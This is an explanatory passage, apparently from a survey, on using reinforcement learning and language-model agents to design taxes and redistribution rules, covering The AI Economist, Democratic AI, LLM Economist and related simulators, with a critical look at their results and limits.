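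But A/B tests can mislead too. *A Field Guide to Personalized Reserve Prices* (Paes Leme, Pál and Vassilvitskii, 2016) distinguishes two ways to apply a separate reserve to each bidder. "Lazy" reserves apply only to the highest bidder, while "eager" reserves exclude everyone who bids below her own reserve before a winner is picked from the rest. It finds that simple A/B tests work for lazy reserves but give wrong conclusions for eager ones.

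With eager reserves, the effect of one bidder's reserve depends on the others' reserves. Suppose A bids 10 and B bids 6, and the seller tests a reserve of 12 for A, so A drops out. If B's reserve is 5, she wins and pays 5, but if it is 7, she drops out too and the seller earns nothing. The seller therefore can't tell from testing A's new reserve how it would perform if B's reserve also changed.

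## What have AI-driven economic simulators shown?

Researchers have also built small simulated economies in which a government learns its policy, usually an income tax. An income tax is a mechanism in which workers' earnings serve as their reports. The government can see what people earn but not how skilled they are, so a skilled worker can pay an unskilled worker's tax by earning less. The simulated workers learn by trial and error how to respond to each tax, while the government is still learning what to charge.

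This research began with Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*. The 2022 version of *The AI Economist* contains the main results.

### A world of gathering, trading and building

In the simulated world, four or ten workers move around a grid, collect wood and stone, and trade them for coins. A worker can turn one unit of each into a house, which earns it 10 to 30 coins depending on its skill. Moving, gathering, trading and building all cost effort. A worker with C coins after tax and a total effort of L has a utility of

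(C^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − L,

where η is a positive number that makes each extra coin worth less than the one before.

A run has 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. At the start of each year, a planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets in 5% increments, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. At the end of the year, it collects the tax and divides the money equally among the workers. The planner sees incomes and market prices but not skills.

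Zheng and colleagues trained planners for two different objectives. One is an average of the workers' utilities that gives more weight to those with low incomes. The other is productivity, the total number of coins, multiplied by equality, which is 1 if everyone has the same and 0 if one worker has everything. If C₁ to C₄ are the coins of four workers from poorest to richest, their definition of the product simplifies to

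2 · C₁ + (4/3) · C₂ + (2/3) · C₃ + 0 · C₄.

If four workers have 10, 20, 30 and 40 coins, the result is 66.7, and it would still be 66.7 if the richest worker had 400. A planner with this objective therefore benefits from the richest worker's coins only by redistributing them to the others. The objective also doesn't account for how hard anyone works.

### Why training both sides at once is unstable

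A tax change alters which actions are worthwhile for workers, so their past experience becomes a poor guide. The planner evaluates each tax by the behaviour of workers who have not yet adapted to it.

Early in training, workers may also learn to do nothing. With the settings in the 2021 version of *The AI Economist*, a worker that moved at every step would need about 745 coins after tax to make up for the effort. A worker that wanders at random earns far less, and high taxes take much of that. If workers do nothing, the planner can't learn which taxes would suit an economy in which they work.

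Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the two sides in stages:

1. Workers train without taxes for tens of millions of steps, while the cost of effort gradually rises to its full level.
2. The planner starts to tax, with a maximum rate of 10% that rises to 100% over 27 million steps. At first it has to choose rates almost at random.
3. The pressure to choose at random fades over the first 50 million steps with taxes. The planner and the workers then adapt to each other for the rest of a billion steps.

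The pressure comes from entropy regularisation, which rewards randomness by adding a bonus to the planner's training objective. The bonus is proportional to the entropy of the planner's choices, −Σ π(a) · log π(a), where π(a) is the probability of choosing rate a. Entropy is about 3 if the planner picks each of 21 rates equally often, and 0 if it always picks the same one. Under random taxes, the workers learn to respond to many schedules before the planner settles on one. When the bonus faded too quickly, the planner failed to improve. Brero and colleagues had the same problem with their shopping platform.

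### Comparison with the Saez formula

The main benchmark is a formula that the economist Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. It gives the best tax rate on the next coin for someone who earns z:

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + α(z) · e(z)).

Here G(z) is the value of an extra coin to people who earn more than z, relative to its value to the average person. The factor α(z) is large when few people earn more than z compared with the number who earn about z. The elasticity e(z) is the percentage by which people raise their income when they keep 1% more of each extra coin. The formula applies to an economy with a single step, in which one worker's choices don't affect another's income.

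Zheng and colleagues first tested their method in an economy of that kind, where 100 workers each choose how many hours to work. The planner learned nearly the same tax schedule as the formula gives and reached about the same welfare. This shows that the training method can find a known optimum.

In the world of gathering and building, the learned taxes raised weighted utility by 8% and equality times productivity by 12% over the formula with four workers. With ten workers, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The learned taxes also did better than a version of the 2018 US federal income tax and no taxes in all six worlds Zheng and colleagues tried, though in one of them the improvement in equality times productivity over the US tax was not statistically significant.

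Gains in weighted utility are the fairer comparison, because Saez's formula maximises a weighted sum of utilities, not equality times productivity. The result also depends on the elasticity used in the formula. In the 2020 version, Zheng and colleagues estimated it by regression and reported a 16% gain in equality times productivity. For the 2022 version, they searched for the elasticity that gave the best results, which makes the formula a stronger baseline. In the four-worker world, regression gives an estimate of about 0.87, but the formula works best with about 3. If G is 0.4 and α is 2, using 3 instead of 0.87 lowers the tax rate from 26% to 9%.

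They attribute much of this mismatch to trade. When the planner raises the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, the most skilled worker builds less and buys less wood and stone. Prices fall, and the two least skilled workers earn less, although their own incomes never reach that bracket. The formula leaves out this effect.

Workers also learned to avoid tax by earning a lot in some years and little in others. Suppose the rate is 60% on income between 40 and 160 coins and 10% on the rest. A worker that earns 160 in each of two years pays 152 in total. If it earns the same total as 40 in the first year and 280 in the second, it pays 92. This worked because the learned schedules taxed middle incomes most heavily. Zheng and colleagues didn't see this behavior under the US tax, whose rates rise with income, so uneven earnings are taxed more. The learned planner lost some revenue to this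 avoidance but still collected more than the tax policies it was compared with.

### Tests with human players

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues tested one learned tax schedule on people who played in groups of four on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job platform, and earned real money. The schedule produced significantly higher weighted utility than the Saez schedule, the US schedule or no taxes. It scored about the same as the Saez schedule on equality times productivity, and only its lead over no taxes on that measure was statistically significant.

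The game left out much of what the planner had been trained for. The researchers could not find a trading screen that people could use easily, so they removed trade, the activity that had made Saez's formula inaccurate. They also kept the tax rates constant throughout the game and cut the bracket limits to a third of their original values because people earned less than the AI workers.

The researchers excluded 14 of the 125 games because the players earned less than 1,000 coins in total. They wanted to remove games with connection problems or inactive players. But total earnings are part of the outcome, so this rule could also have removed games in which a tax discouraged people from working.

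### A redistribution rule that wins votes

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) uses people's judgments of the outcome instead of a welfare function chosen by the researchers. In its game, one player receives 10 coins in every round, and the other three all receive the same number, between 2 and 10. Each player decides privately how much to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule divides it among the players.

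The table shows three traditional rules. In the example, the first player contributes 5 of her 10 coins and the others each contribute both of their coins, so there are 17.6 coins to divide. For each traditional rule, the last column gives the share of people who preferred the learned rule, across all starting amounts.

| Traditional rule | First player receives | Each other player receives | Votes for the learned rule |
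|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares ("strict egalitarian") | 4.4 | 4.4 | 66.2% |
| In proportion to coins contributed ("libertarian") | 8.0 | 3.2 | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction of her coins each player contributed ("liberal egalitarian") | 2.5 | 5.0 | 54.5% |

Training on live players would have been too slow and expensive, so the reinforcement-learning algorithm explored with virtual players, which were neural networks that imitated how people had played in about 4,000 pilot records. A virtual player tended to vote for the rule that had paid it more relative to its starting amount. The algorithm adjusted its redistribution rule to win as many of these votes as possible against a rival rule. Koster and colleagues then tested the resulting rule on people, added the new data and trained again.

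In the final tests, new groups played ten rounds under each of two rules and then voted. The chance of playing the last rounds under a rule equalled its share of the group's four votes. Each vote raised the chosen rule's chance by 25 percentage points, so voting honestly was a dominant strategy.

The learned rule paid people roughly according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. Its advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule disappeared when starting amounts were most unequal, at 10 coins against 4 or 2. In those games, it won 47.4% of the votes, which is not reliably different from half. The learned rule won 62.4% of the votes against human referees, who were former players who had practised for about an hour and earned money for each vote.

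To test whether the human data mattered, Koster and colleagues also trained a second rule on simulated players who maximised their own earnings, as the workers in *The AI Economist* maximise their own utility. People preferred the first rule by 57.2% to 42.8%. With unequal starting amounts, the second rule paid the richest player so little that she soon stopped contributing, which left less for everybody. With equal amounts, the two rules were about equally popular.

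According to Rawat, the survey *Deep mechanism design* (2025) notes that models that imitate people are not robust to people who know they are being modelled and act strategically. Koster and colleagues also warn that a rule trained to win votes may favour a majority at a minority's expense.

### Later simulators

Later projects have used more workers, more data or language models. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2021) applied Zheng and colleagues' method to pandemic policy. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaced the neural networks with language models, and TaxAgent (2025) also uses a language model to set taxes. TaxAI (2024) and MARL-BC (2026), which Rawat describes, simulate many more households. EconGym (2025) is a testbed in which users can combine households, firms, banks and governments.

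| Simulator | Who explores | What it optimises | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic simulator | US states and the federal government | A mix of fewer deaths and higher output | Past policies |
| TaxAI | Up to 10,000 households and a government | Social welfare | A genetic algorithm and dynamic programming |
| LLM Economist | 100 workers and a planner | The sum of utilities, each divided by income | The US federal tax and the Saez formula |
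| TaxAgent | A planner facing simulated households | A balance of equality and productivity | The Saez formula, the US federal tax and no taxes |
| EconGym | Whichever roles the user chooses | Depends on the task | Other algorithms and economic rules |
| MARL-BC | Households | Each household's own utility, with no planner | Textbook models |

LLM Economist never updates its models' weights. The planner receives a written record of earlier tax schedules and the welfare they produced, with instructions to explore first, then settle on what worked. Each worker receives an invented biography, such as that of a start-up founder who dislikes taxes, and decides how many hours to work. The planner and workers all run on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

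The planner needed to give the workers time to adapt. With tax years of 8 steps, it reached 62% of the best achievable welfare, and with 128 steps it reached 90%. Years of 256 steps did equally well, although that run had time for only about 23 tax years, the fewest of any run. In one comparison, the planner reached 85% with instructions to explore and to settle, 78% without the instruction to explore, and 63% without the instruction to settle.

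In Karten and colleagues' detailed results, carefully tuned Saez tax schedules did better than the planner's, although the researchers state in their abstract that the planner improves on Saez's solutions. With seven tax brackets, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93% over the US tax, and a tuned Saez schedule raised it by 114%. A tuned schedule also did better with three brackets. The researchers found both tuned schedules by starting from the planner's solution, which counts in the planner's favour.

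These percentages don't show that workers were much better off, because the measure divides each worker's utility by her pre-tax income and so can rise when she earns less. Suppose a worker earns 100 and has a utility of 20, which adds 0.2 to the total. If a new tax leads her to earn only 50 and her utility falls to 15, she adds 0.3 even though she is worse off.

Karten and colleagues also let workers elect the planner. In a run with three workers, two of them repeatedly elected each other planner, and the third got about 25% less utility. Koster and colleagues describe this danger to minorities.

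### How well the claims hold up

The choice of welfare function can change which policy looks best. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, the Saez tax always beat the US tax on weighted utility, but the US tax often won on equality times productivity. One response is to report several policies. Rawat describes a climate-policy simulator, JUSTICE (2025), whose designers trained policies for 100 weightings of global temperature and economic output. They kept every policy that no other policy beat on both, leaving others to choose among them.

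Learned policies also depend on details of the simulated world. When Zheng and colleagues repeated training in the same world, they got similar taxes, but different worlds produced clearly different ones. In worlds divided by water, even the starting positions of the two most skilled workers affected whether high incomes were taxed at higher or lower rates than low incomes. Zheng and colleagues could not explain these tax schedules intuitively, and took the differences as evidence that the method adapts well. For a real government, a small error in the model could therefore lead to the wrong tax.

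Researchers have done little to test the simulators' behaviour against real data. Zheng and colleagues adjusted skills and effort costs so that simulated incomes roughly matched the US distribution in 2018. Karten and colleagues drew their workers' skills from a distribution fitted to US census data. Neither step shows that the simulated workers respond to taxes as people do, and some results suggest that they can't. In a 2025 study that Rawat describes, Mi and colleagues found a policy in the TaxAI economy that raised output per person to nineteen times its level under the 2022 US federal tax, which no income tax could plausibly do in a real country.

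The pandemic simulator is tied more closely to data. Trott and colleagues fitted it to US records of infections, vaccinations and unemployment, and the learned policies still did well when infection rates were over- or underestimated. That robustness guards against wrong numbers in the model but not against important omissions.

Zheng and colleagues argue that their framework escapes the Lucas critique, the objection that past data can't show how people will behave under a new policy. The simulated workers adapt to every new tax, but only with the actions and goals the designers gave them. They can shift income between years, for example, but can't hide it. Rawat calls the results "suggestive rather than decisive", partly because people may respond in ways the simulation doesn't allow.

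These policies also lack anything like a proof of truthfulness, which covers every possible lie. A simulated tax is tested only against the strategies that the simulated workers happened to learn. If they missed a better way to avoid it, real taxpayers might find one, and the tax would raise less than predicted. Trott and colleagues acknowledge few guarantees of finding exact equilibria when both sides learn. The same economy can also settle in more than one way. Rawat describes a 2022 simulation by Curry and colleagues, with 100 consumers, 10 firms and a government, that had several quite different approximate equilibria.

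The main argument for simulators is that theory can't solve these economies. According to Zheng and colleagues, models with several time steps quickly become too hard to analyse, and concrete results exist only for two steps. Their simulated economy has ten tax years and workers who trade with one another. In simpler cases where theory has an answer, learning methods have found it. Besides the match with Saez's formula, MARL-BC reproduced a standard model with one household and, with 529 households, the wealth distribution of a well-known model of inequality. These checks support the solution method but don't show that the larger simulated economies are realistic. Even so, a simulator can reveal effects worth looking for in real data, such as the fall in poor workers' incomes when the planner taxed their customer more.

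The researchers advise against using the policies. Zheng and colleagues write that their results "are not ready to be implemented as real-world policy", and warn that someone could manipulate a future version to increase inequality and hide behind the AI system. Koster and colleagues reject "AI government" and present their method as a way to develop proposals, with elected representatives deciding whether to carry them out.
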